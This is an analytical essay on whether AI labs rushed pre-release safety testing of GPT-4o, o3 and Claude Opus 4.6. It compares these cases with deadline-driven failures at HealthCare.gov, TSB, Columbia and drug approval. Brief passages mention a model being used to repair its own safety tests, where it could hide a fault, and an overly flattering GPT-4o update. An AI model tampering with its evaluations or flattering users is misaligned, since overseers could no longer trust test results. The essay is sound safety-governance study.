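Safety specialists disagree about how much the outcome should matter. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, counts a violation as human error only if it fails to achieve what the person wanted or has unexpected bad effects. Mascini objects that people have to act before they know the outcome. He thinks accident investigators tend to judge people too harshly, while researchers who study only accident-free organisations judge them too kindly, since those organisations may have been safe by luck. He would judge people by the risks they took. His approach suits AI testing better, because the lack of a catastrophe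 after a release is weak evidence that a week of tests was enough.

### Reason's twelve varieties

Reason's scheme starts from the idea that it can be wrong to follow a rule and right to break one. He asks whether a good rule, a bad rule or no rule covered the task, and then what the person did. He calls an act "rewarding" if it satisfied the person's own goals.

| Rule | What the person does | Reason's name for it |
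|---|---|---|
| Good | Follows it and is content to | Correct and rewarding compliance |
| Good | Follows it but finds it irksome | Correct but unrewarding compliance |
| Good | Breaks it and gains something personally | Incorrect but rewarding violation |
| Good | Breaks it without any such reward | Mistaken circumvention, or misvention |
| Good | Breaks it to cause damage | Malicious circumvention, or malvention |
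| Bad | Follows it and is content to | Incorrect but rewarding compliance |
| Bad | Follows it without any such reward | Mistaken compliance, or mispliance |
| Bad | Breaks it and is content to | Correct violation |
| Bad | Breaks it but feels uneasy | Correct but unrewarding violation |
| Bad | Follows it to the letter to cause disruption | Malicious compliance, or malpliance |
| None | Improvises with an acceptable result | Correct improvisation |
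| None | Improvises with a bad result | Mistaken improvisation |

The 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform shows why the quality of a rule matters. After an explosion, the emergency procedures required staff to gather in the galley area, near the top of the platform. A fireball hit that area over an hour later, and most of those who had obeyed died. Some divers disobeyed, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. The divers committed a correct violation, because the rule they broke was wrong for the situation. Following such a rule, as their colleagues did, is a mispliance.

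In a misvention, someone deliberately breaks a good rule and is wrong about the danger. Reason's main example is the Chernobyl operators. They committed a violation by deliberately shutting down the safety systems, and they also made a mistake, because they apparently didn't understand the physics of the reactor. So the same act can be both a violation and an error, as when an executive knowingly skips a promised safety test in the false belief that it would have found nothing.

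Mistaken improvisation is an error but not a violation. People facing a new problem without a procedure have to work by trial and error, so some of their attempts will fail. Reason adds that such a failure can be unlucky as well as mistaken, and that the outcome depends largely on how much error the situation tolerates. AI testers are often in this position because their field has few settled procedures.

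The scheme separates a misvention from an ordinary rewarding violation partly by whether the person who broke the rule benefited. This is awkward because the benefit may go to somebody else. Reason lists "meets a deadline" among the benefits that people see in breaking rules, but if a company skips a promised test, the tester may gain nothing while the executive gets the launch. Reason regards rewarding violations as dangerous because people who benefit from a violation tend to repeat it.

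### GPT-4o

OpenAI's preparedness team had a week for its final tests of GPT-4o and, according to its representative, completed them. No rule entitled the team to more time. The testers followed the rules on timing but disliked doing so, which Reason would call correct but unrewarding compliance.

The argument for a situational violation is better for the tests of fine-tuned versions, which OpenAI had promised and its staff did not fully carry out. The testers couldn't move the launch, and Murati reportedly refused to give them more time. Like the railway shunter with the short shackle, they could finish on time or follow the rule, but not both. Even the Energy Institute's strict definition would cover this if nobody could have done all the promised work by 13 May.

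Time may not have been the reason, though, and cost is at least as likely an explanation. OpenAI did fine-tune GPT-4o at some point. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on a later model, o3-mini, mentions that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after such training, but gives no comparable results for newer models. If the May deadline had been the only obstacle, OpenAI would probably have run these tests on later models, for which it had promised to allow more time.

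"Trade-off" better describes what the leaders did. They knew in April that time would be short, agreed on a fallback version and held back the voice features. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. The representative said in the *Washington Post* report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives.

Murati was also used to making such decisions. Fortune (2024) reports that she often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, and she had delayed some earlier launches. If she had the power to delay this one too, her refusal to do so was a choice.

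It was not an open trade-off, though, because the public learned about the shortened tests only in July, and OpenAI told the *Post* that it "didn't cut corners". To make the trade-off openly, OpenAI would have had to say that it was accepting more risk for the sake of speed.

That denial fits the error explanation better. If the leaders sincerely believed a week was enough, they didn't think they were accepting any extra risk. They had some grounds for this belief, including months of tests on earlier versions and the preparedness representative's own view that the week sufficed. But other safety staff had reportedly wanted longer, and the representative later said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". The leaders could still have heard the warnings and honestly disagreed.

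The disputed persuasion result could settle whether it was an error to think a week of testing was enough. If GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's threshold, a week was too short. If the later tests were faulty, as OpenAI says, the original rating may have been right.

### o3

The outside testers who had less than a week with o3 also broke no rule, and neither did METR, which openly reported the limits of its three weeks of work.

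For OpenAI's own staff, however, the promise to test fine-tuned versions still applied while they were testing o3. If they knew about the promise and dropped the tests to meet the launch date, they committed a situational violation. But at least one former employee was unsure what the company had promised.

OpenAI's leaders could hardly have been unaware of the promise, since the company had published it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that no standard requirement for fine-tuning exists, and that it follows best practices and documents them transparently. The industry indeed had no common standard, but OpenAI had set a requirement for itself, so its leaders probably committed a violation. The violation was not situational, because they controlled the schedule and the budget that made the promise hard to keep. Since they got their release, it was the rewarding kind that Reason expects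 people to repeat.

They might reply that the rule was a bad one. OpenAI deleted the requirement the day before it released o3, perhaps because it had concluded that these tests weren't worth running. In that case, leaving them out was a correct violation, and NOPSEMA does advise organisations to review their rules when people break a bad one with good results. But OpenAI could have changed the rule before it stopped following it, and it seems to have stopped following it first.

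In defending the o3 schedule, OpenAI seems partly to describe a trade-off and partly to claim that it gave up nothing. Its head of safety systems spoke of a good balance between speed and thoroughness, which implies giving up some of one for the other. But OpenAI also suggested that automation made up for the lost weeks. If it did, the shorter schedule was neither a trade-off nor an error. If it didn't, and the leaders thought it did, they were wrong about the tests and also broke their promise. That combination is close to a misvention, except that the leaders profited from it.

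### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic came closest to an open trade-off with Opus 4.6, and its leaders clearly had the authority to make one. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which level of safeguards the release required.

They also knew that the evidence was uncertain. Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the scores beyond which Anthropic's tests could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed it could do this with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might already be close if it had powerful enough software around it. On biological weapons,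 Anthropic wrote that the case for ruling out the next danger level was less clear than it would like.

Anthropic published all this in the system card. It also disclosed that outside evaluators had little time for testing and that its own staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to repair the tests. A cautious customer could have read this and decided to wait.

Still, the disclosure was incomplete. Anthropic published its separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model on 10 February, five days after the launch. It also acknowledged the time pressure without saying who had set the date, whether anyone had asked for a delay, or what the testers would have done with another two weeks. Readers could see that Anthropic had accepted some uncertainty, but not how much of it came from the schedule.

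Anthropic's testers seem to have been improvising, since the company's published policy had no rule on whether a model could help repair the software used to test it. The improvisation was correct if Opus 4.6 changed nothing important, but mistaken if it hid a fault. Apollo also improvised, sensibly, when it declined to give a verdict.

The European code of practice could change how Anthropic's leaders should be judged. Anthropic had signed the code, although the European Commission could not yet enforce the rules behind it. If giving outside evaluators only a few days did not meet the code's requirements, the leaders broke a rule they had accepted, and their decision was more than a trade-off even if they were open about it.

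### Anthropic's late evaluations

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). In the October 2024 entry, which covers the evaluations its staff finished three days late, Anthropic says it lengthened the interval between tests to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

This case looks more like a situational violation by testers than the GPT-4o or o3 cases do. A written rule set the date, the staff apparently couldn't do the work well by then, and they put the work ahead of the deadline. That verdict could change, because the log doesn't record whether anyone chose to run late or only noticed afterwards. Anthropic also called the definition of the interval ambiguous, so on another reading the staff may not have been late.

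If they did choose to be late, it was probably a correct violation. The interval existed so that Anthropic would know what its models could do. Meeting the deadline with poor tests would have defeated that purpose, and would have been what Reason calls a mispliance, or mistaken compliance.

Mascini found that workers at the coke factory most often broke rules because they considered them foolish or counterproductive, and that the workers were sometimes right. But he warns that people who face a danger every day can stop noticing it. Staff who are three days late for a good reason might later accept a worse reason for being three weeks late.

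The leaders' part in this case was an error. They set an interval that proved too short for good work, and they apparently did not expect this. Once they knew, they disclosed the breach and changed the rule.

More time would not have helped anyone meet one requirement in the same log entry. The old policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", roughly a safety margin that lets tests give warning before a larger model becomes dangerous. In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish this margin. It explained that it had no technique that could predict one with confidence, and it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Because staff could not have complied, this departure may be situational even under the Energy Institute's strict definition, but the obstacle was a lack of knowledge.

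Some of the evaluations also lacked standard elicitation techniques. This may have been a violation if someone left them out to save time, but it was a lapse if nobody noticed. Anthropic says it now tracks such gaps systematically, which suggests that it previously didn't.

### The verdicts

Gill points out that a rule-breaker and an observer may classify the same act differently. These verdicts are based on what each group could control.

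| Case | Testers | Leaders | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Complied on time; possible situational violation over fine-tuned versions | Trade-off that they did not disclose at the time | Why OpenAI did not run the promised tests before launch; whether the later persuasion results were sound |
| o3 | No violation by outside testers; possible situational violation by OpenAI's staff | Probable violation, but not a situational one | Whether those who approved the test plan had the promise in mind; whether the tests were worth doing |
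| Claude Opus 4.6 | Improvisation where no rule applied | Trade-off, mostly open | Whether anyone asked for a delay; whether the time given to outsiders was appropriate under the European code |
| Anthropic's late evaluations | Situational violation, probably a correct one | Error in setting the interval, later disclosed and corrected | Whether staff chose to run late; how Anthropic defined the interval |

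The verdict on o3's leaders is the least certain, because it depends on what they knew when they approved the test plan. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the plan and its reasons for leaving out the fine-tuned versions.

### Objections to the category

The idea of a situational violation may not fit AI testers, because safety scientists developed it for manual workers with written procedures, whereas AI testers are highly paid specialists who often invent their own methods. Gill's review also covers only individuals who break their organisation's rules, not organisations that break their own.

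But industrial work is less tied to written procedures than this suggests. Reason cites a survey of about 4,000 people at an English petrochemical plant. Around 80 per cent used written procedures for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30 per cent did so when solving problems and 10 per cent during maintenance. Violations aren't confined to manual workers either, since some managers at Mascini's coke factory ignored safety rules that they enforced on others. The category of violation can therefore apply to an AI laboratory wherever someone has written down a specific promise. Most decisions about testing time aren't covered by such a promise, and for those the objection is right and "improvisation" is the better word.

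The companies also wrote these rules themselves. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that such policies remain voluntary in the United States and suggests that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude 4 Opus. Breaking a promise may seem no worse than changing one's mind if a company can drop the promise whenever it likes.

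A developer that breaks its own testing rule commits a violation if the rule was in force at the time, just as a factory worker does by ignoring a rule the factory wrote. But unlike the worker, the developer can delete a requirement, even the night before a launch. Outsiders therefore need to check which version applied during the tests as well as on release day. It would also be unfortunate if criticism fell only on companies that make specific promises, because the safest course would then be to promise nothing.

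A more serious difficulty arises when leaders choose a deadline themselves and then cite the pressure it created as an excuse. They would probably answer that they had little choice because competitors were about to launch and investors expected growth. Mascini has some sympathy for people in the middle of such a chain of pressure. He describes an Austrian mine manager who ignored safety measures for years before a collapse killed ten miners. The manager said the mine's owner wanted higher profits, and Mascini accepts that the owner would have punished him for following the rules strictly.

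Murati may have been in a similar position. The Raine family alleges that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward. If so, and if she could not overrule him, the date was partly a condition of her job too, and her position was closer to the testers'. But this reasoning does not apply to whoever could have moved the date. Google's event gave OpenAI a commercial reason to launch on 13 May, but OpenAI could still have launched in June by accepting a little less publicity, whereas the shunter had no way to lengthen the shackle.

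NOPSEMA suggests why executives may nevertheless feel that they have no choice. Meeting a production target brings a definite benefit, while safety work only might prevent an accident, so the target tends to look more valuable. This helps explain a bad decision but doesn't make it a situational violation. NOPSEMA also warns that front-line measures can't fully make up for decisions at the top, which is a good reason not to blame only the testers.

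The most difficult objection is that the people at risk never agreed to the trade-off. An open trade-off requires disclosure, but telling people about a risk does not mean they consent to it. A customer can read a model's system card and decide not to use it, but somebody harmed by a weapon that another person built with the model's help may never have heard of the model.

Some companies have defended early release by arguing that only real use reveals certain faults. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said in 2023, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He had a point about ordinary faults, since a laboratory can't reproduce everything millions of people will do with a chatbot. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because the first sign of a fault might be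 the catastrophe itself. It also depends on users having agreed to act as testers, when most presumably think the product is finished.

Calling a decision an open trade-off therefore means only that the company was honest about it. The decision might still have been reckless, or unfair to people who had no say. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes on Opus 4.6, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wanted independent evaluators with real authority. A government that gave them that authority could at least claim to act for people who never use the model, which no developer can do.

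## What happened in other fields when testing was shortened to meet a date?

Official investigators have described in detail how a fixed date affected safety checks on a government website, a bank's computer system and the space shuttle, all of which failed. Covid-19 vaccine developers were under at least as much pressure in 2020, but they still ran large trials and finished in under a year.

### HealthCare.gov, 2013

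HealthCare.gov, the website where people in most American states buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on 1 October 2013. Only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day. The inspector general's office of the US health department interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a case study of what went wrong (HHS OIG, 2016).

The Act required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014 but didn't specify when the website had to open. The planned opening had already slipped once, from July to October 2013. Some staff at the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), still thought the law fixed the October date. The main contractor never asked for more time because it assumed CMS would not go back on the White House's public commitment. Officials also feared a late opening would help opponents in Congress repeal the Act. In 2013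 nobody in CMS's leadership seriously discussed a delay.

Testing ran out of time mainly because the website wasn't finished. CMS was still changing its requirements that year, and the parts arrived too late for a complete end-to-end test of whether they all worked together. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor said. Another said it was "suicide" to skip that test. CMS's technical team still prioritised opening on time over testing. One official described the launch as a test, after which CMS would fix the problems, as it had done with other large programmes.

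CMS had received 18 documented warnings by July 2013. That month, a fairly simple component for creating accounts missed its date, and a week later staff found 105 defects in it. But reports of problems had become so common that they no longer alarmed anyone. Some staff stopped passing them on, mostly because they expected to succeed in the end. CMS postponed several features, including the Spanish-language site. This was sensible because it left less to build and test before the deadline, but CMS made most of these postponements in the last few weeks.

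Security testing was also incomplete. A week before the launch, CMS's chief information security officer warned that the main system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements. Federal guidelines require a senior official to accept such a risk in writing. Three days later, the head of CMS signed a temporary authorisation on the condition that staff finish the security tests within six months. She had the authority to make that trade-off, but she also ran the agency that had to meet the launch date.

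Five days before the launch, a limited test showed that the site could handle far fewer users than planned, and CMS asked a supplier to double the computing capacity in 72 hours. On launch day, 250,000 people used the site at once, and it began to fail within two hours. The traffic was five times what CMS had expected, but faulty software also contributed to the failure. CMS and its contractors got the site working for large numbers of people within two months, and 5.4 million had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period.

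HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing. It named the fixed deadline as one of several conditions that made the project risky, and criticised CMS for keeping to it despite poor progress. Another month under the old management would probably not have saved the launch, because the repairs took two months even after CMS had reorganised the work and brought in outside experts.

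### TSB, 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and aimed to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell expected this to save about £160 million a year.

TSB made its first plan by working backwards from its target date, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). The bank later acknowledged that this target, November 2017, was "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". It had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make staff and suppliers work quickly. In September 2017, TSB decided that it needed a new plan. Nine days later it announced that it would move its customers in the first quarter of 2018, although its board did not approve the new plan for almost another month. The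 bank soon fell behind that plan too, and moved its customers over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018.

According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB had planned to run the different types of test largely one after another. As the tests fell behind schedule, it ran some in parallel and changed the scope of others. Testing ended on 17 April, the day before the board considered a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready.

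The most damaging change to the testing involved two data centres that were supposed to run at the same time, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together under heavy use. Shortly before the move, its IT department accepted a proposal from its supplier SABIS, a Sabadell subsidiary, to test only one. The department decided this informally, without documenting it or telling anyone more senior. The two centres had inconsistent settings, and many customers couldn't use internet or mobile banking. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, testing both centres together would probably have revealed the fault.

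Lack of time may not have been the main reason for dropping that test. TSB had considered the risk that testing both centres would disrupt services already running on the platform, but not the risk of skipping the test. The IT staff deliberately departed from the plan but seem to have thought this was harmless. With more time, they might have found a way to test both centres without disrupting customers.

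People close to the testing of HealthCare.gov had warned of trouble, but TSB's leaders received reassurance. Their supplier SABIS wrote in a letter on 5 April that it was confident in the platform, though some tests were still under way. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that this letter, and the confirmations from other suppliers that supported it, were partly statements of good intentions. The final test report included the fact that TSB had not tested digital banking on both data centres together, but this was not explicitly pointed out in a memo about the tests.

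TSB did not get back to normal until 10 December 2018. By the following April, it had received 225,492 complaints about the move and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators later fined it £48.65 million in total, according to the Bank of England. The bank's former chief information officer was also fined about £82,000. The Bank of England faulted him for not properly considering whether to investigate further before he assured the board that the supplier was ready.

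In 2019, the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board had hired to investigate, concluded that "TSB went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete" (quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*). The firm thought the board had asked some good questions but missed certain "common sense challenges".

The board disagreed with parts of the report. TSB (2019) said that the evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, had indicated that the platform was ready, and that it had transferred every customer's account "to the penny". This reasonably answers any suggestion that the board knowingly gambled, but a pilot with 1,600 people could hardly show how the platform would cope with five million.

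Neither regulator blamed the date alone. The Financial Conduct Authority found that problems with settings, capacity and software directly caused the breakdown. It also found failings in testing, risk management, supplier oversight and planning, including an overambitious timetable. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted that TSB had always intended to wait until it was ready. TSB had postponed the move by more than five months but still did not notice that a test was missing.

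### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines at length whether a deadline affected how NASA dealt with the foam problem. The case concerns safety decisions more broadly than testing, since nobody is known to have shortened a test that would have revealed the damage to the wing.

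The deadline was for a different flight, which was due to deliver a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, more than a year after *Columbia*'s launch. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The date came from a 2001 planning exercise and was realistic at the time. Managers assumed they could postpone it if necessary.

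Delays then used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To save time, the shuttle and station programmes reduced some testing, did more tasks in parallel and planned work over the holidays. They also skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements. By December, managers estimated that Node 2 would still be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

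During *Columbia*'s last mission, seven flight controllers lacked current certification. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers had either been willing to delay the renewals or been too busy to notice they were overdue. The first would be a violation and the second a lapse, and the schedule could have caused either.

Senior managers told the investigators that there was no undue pressure to meet the date, but the workforce said there was, and the investigators believed the workforce. One worker doubted that "people were being given enough time to work the problems correctly". Employees were proud of NASA's can-do attitude and found it hard to admit that something couldn't or shouldn't be done.

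In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster rocket on another flight. Managers had classed every earlier loss of this kind that they knew about as an "in-flight anomaly". This time they chose a less serious category and set the deadline for an explanation after the next launch. They later moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s launch. While *Columbia* was in orbit, staff made three requests for pictures of the wing, but managers ultimately declined to obtain them. The manager who chaired the mission team asked about the foam mostly because of how it might affect the next flight.

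The investigators concluded only that the date for Node 2 "may well have subtly influenced" the way managers handled both foam strikes. Managers downgraded the October strike when the schedule had almost no slack, which supports this suspicion. But NASA's design rules had always prohibited the tank from shedding foam, and debris had still hit the shuttle on every flight. Managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem years before anyone chose the date. This was a routine violation, and the deadline can at most have made it worse.

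NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, had often mentioned the February 2004 date. When a reporter asked whether he felt some accountability for the accident, he replied "Absolutely" and added that he felt accountable for everything at the agency, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003). He accepted general responsibility but did not quite admit that the date had mattered.

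### The Covid-19 vaccines, 2020

In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have the first doses of a Covid-19 vaccine ready by January 2021. President Trump wanted a vaccine sooner and repeatedly suggested it could arrive before the election on 3 November.

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020 they prepared large trials while small ones were still running, and did some animal studies during the first human trials instead of before them. Companies and governments also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed its trial, they would have had to throw the doses away, which would have wasted a great deal of money but not harmed any patients.

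The main trials remained large. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna about 30,000, and half the participants in each trial received a placebo. A vaccine trial can produce a result only after enough participants have caught the disease, and in late 2020 the virus was spreading fast. According to the report on Pfizer's trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the main result was based on 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. The same trial would have taken much longer in a milder outbreak.

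The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans may receive a vaccine, published its criteria before the results came in. In June 2020, it said that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective. In October, it added that developers should follow at least half of the participants for at least two months after their last dose. It explained that serious side effects of vaccines generally begin within six weeks.

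Requiring two months of follow-up made authorisation before the election practically impossible. The White House held up the October guidance, so the FDA put the same standard into briefing papers for its outside advisers. The White House then gave way, and Trump called the new rules a "political hit job". Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November. The advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

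The *Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. By then the FDA had its advisers' vote and the trial results, including two months of follow-up, so a threat could only have brought the announcement forward by hours.

The FDA did give up some evidence for speed. When it granted the vaccine full approval the following August, researchers had followed about 12,000 recipients for at least six months. Two months of follow-up could not show how long protection would last, and a trial of this size could not detect very rare harms. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial, so by the rule of three, a side effect could have affected as many as one person in 7,000 without appearing once. Regulators linked the vaccines to rare cases of inflamed heart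 muscle, mostly in young men, only in 2021, after millions of people had received them. But the FDA made the trade-off openly, because it had told the public what evidence it would accept, and why, before anyone had to decide whether to have the injection.

### Overlapping steps and omitting them

The vaccine developers saved time mostly by overlapping steps, starting one before the previous one had finished. CMS omitted its complete end-to-end test, and TSB omitted the joint test of its data centres. But overlapping can also be risky. TSB overlapped its tests too, and the Financial Conduct Authority counted that among the bank's failings.

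Overlapping testing with later work is safe only if a bad result can still stop the project before it harms anyone. A failed vaccine trial would have stopped the injections, however many doses were waiting in warehouses. TSB, however, was still running tests when it gave Lloyds formal notice that it was leaving. Its board approved the notice on 10 April, a week before testing ended. NASA went on launching shuttles while it investigated the foam, and CMS opened its website with months of security tests still to do. The astronauts who flew before NASA finished investigating were no better protected than if it had skipped the investigation.

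The product also has to stay much the same between testing and release. Volunteers in the vaccine trials received essentially the same product that the public later got. At HealthCare.gov, by contrast, contractors were changing the software "on the fly" until the launch, so even if the site had passed a test in August, the result might have meant little by October.

AI developers overlap steps in both ways. OpenAI's dry runs before GPT-4o arrived were harmless, because the company could have launched an older version if the real tests had gone badly. Testing a checkpoint while training continues also leaves time to act on a bad result, but the result may not apply to the finished model. METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after its release, which resembles CMS's plan for its security tests.

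The vaccine case also differs in who could refuse the date. Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, but the FDA set the standard of evidence, and Pfizer could not sell its vaccine in the United States without the FDA's permission. In the other cases, the people who could have said no were also responsible for delivering on time. The head of CMS was responsible for opening the website. TSB's move needed approval from its own board and from the board of Sabadell, which expected the savings. NASA's managers had to show their administrator every month how many spare days they had left.

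The FDA arguably had a better reason to hurry than any of them. By December 2020, thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day, and critics could fairly point out that waiting two months would mean more deaths. If the FDA could insist on its evidence in those circumstances, a rival's product launch is a weak reason for an AI developer to go without such evidence.

### How AI testing compares

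The four cases differ in ways that also matter for AI.

| Case | Written criteria for passing | Who gave approval | Could they undo the launch? | Did they know what to test for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | Security requirements, which CMS postponed meeting | Head of the agency running the project | They could repair the site after opening | Yes |
| TSB | Performance targets, some of which TSB lowered | Boards of TSB and its owner | No | Yes |
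| *Columbia* | The tank should not shed foam, though it always had | NASA's own managers | No | Largely |
| Covid-19 vaccines | At least 50 per cent effective; median of two months' follow-up | A separate regulator | They could stop further injections | Largely |

Written criteria protect a test only if the people under pressure can't change them. When TSB's internet banking missed its target in performance tests, the bank lowered the target, according to Tech Monitor. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM, which TSB called in after the breakdown, wrote that it had seen no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB pointed out that IBM had formed this view after only three days. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted a similar observation by the physicist Richard Feynman. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, he wrote that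 when engineers can't keep up with a schedule, the criteria change "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights can still go ahead.

AI developers have written criteria. OpenAI, for instance, set its thresholds for persuasion before it tested GPT-4o. But its thresholds specify how dangerous a result must be, not how much evidence the company needs before it trusts a reassuring result. The FDA specified both. AI developers also write their own criteria and can change them late, whereas Pfizer could not change the FDA's standard. The day before it released o3, OpenAI dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models.

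AI developers also mostly approve their own releases. OpenAI's safety panel advises its leaders, who then decide. Outside evaluators can decline to vouch for a model, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, but they can't block its release. The European Commission is more independent, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers for inadequate testing, but developers don't need its permission before releasing a model.

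AI companies have an advantage in undoing a release, at least with models that run on their own computers. TSB could not return to its old system once it had moved its customers' data, whereas OpenAI took only four days to withdraw its overly flattering update to GPT-4o. A company can also release a product in stages. In an account quoted by Computer Weekly, IBM described another bank that rehearsed its move several times, reversed it and fixed the problems, then opened the new system to staff and selected customers before everyone else. OpenAI also staged its release of GPT-4o by holding back the voice feature.

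This advantage is smaller than it looks for the most serious risks. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or weapon instructions that a model has already given someone. The developer also has to notice a problem before fixing it. HealthCare.gov's faults were obvious within two hours, but a model could help someone plan an attack without the developer finding out.

The biggest difference between AI testing and the other cases is how little anyone knows about what to test for. CMS knew that it needed an end-to-end test, TSB had the joint test in its plan, and NASA had a rule about foam. They could have prevented much of the harm by taking more time or acting on what they already knew. AI testers may still have to devise the test they need.

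It is also harder to say how many days of testing are enough for an AI model. The FDA could defend two months because experience with earlier vaccines showed when side effects tend to appear. Nobody has comparable evidence about how long it takes to find a model's dangerous abilities. The 20 business days in the European code of practice may be sensible, but they are based on much less experience.

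### The launches nobody investigated

Official investigations usually follow failures, and a rushed launch that goes well rarely gets the same scrutiny. Accident reports therefore can't show how often shortened testing leads to failure, or even whether it makes failure more likely.

Suppose 100 organisations rush a launch and another 100 take their time, and five in each group fail, so rushing has made no difference to the failure rate. Inquiries into the five rushed failures would probably all find a tight deadline, incomplete tests and warnings that managers ignored. Even if every report were accurate, a reader of all five would wrongly conclude that tight deadlines had made failure more likely.

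The reports contain hints of these missing cases. One CMS official recalled feeling before the launch that "it is always like this on major projects". If that was right, many other projects had the same symptoms and turned out well enough. Investigators also know where the fault was and can trace it back to the decision that mattered. TSB's staff made many decisions about testing before April 2018, and the one about the data centres stood out only afterwards.

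The vaccine case has the opposite bias, because people cite it as a model knowing that the vaccines worked. Russia omitted a major stage of testing when it approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after tests on only 76 people and before the large trial had begun. The trial later reported that the vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, although some scientists questioned the data. Russia's decision may still have been reckless, but anyone who looked only at failures would miss it.

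Successful launches can mislead people too. By the time *Columbia* was lost, NASA had flown more than a hundred missions on which debris hit the shuttle, and almost all had come home safely. Managers concluded from this record that foam strikes were not a serious danger. An AI company could make the same mistake after testing ten models for a week each and releasing them without a disaster.

Accident reports are better for explaining how a deadline can lead to failure than for estimating how much deadlines raise the chance of it. A test is cut back, the people deciding whether to launch don't learn what it left out, and the launch goes ahead. To estimate the added risk, researchers also need records of decisions that turned out well, which they have for thousands of drug approvals.

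## Do deadlines measurably weaken safety checks?

Most researchers who have compared rushed and unhurried checks in drug approval and auditing found that the rushed checks let more problems through. Drug approval is the closest parallel to AI testing, because reviewers must decide by a set date whether a product is safe enough to release, and doctors and patients then report what goes wrong. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, though, and a study based on the US drug regulator's own database found no link between the agency's deadlines and later safety problems.

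### The FDA's review clock

Before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it took too long. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act required drug companies to pay fees that let the agency hire more staff. In return, the FDA had to review nine out of ten applications on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months (ten after 1997) for the rest. If the agency missed this target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. Once a drug had missed its deadline, reviewers had much less reason to hurry, because finishing the review could no longer help meet the target.

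Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) then studied a longer period.

They first checked whether the deadlines had changed when drugs were approved, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the surge in approvals moved with it. This is good evidence that the deadlines caused the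 surge, because it is hard to see why ordinary drugs would otherwise have become ready two months sooner.

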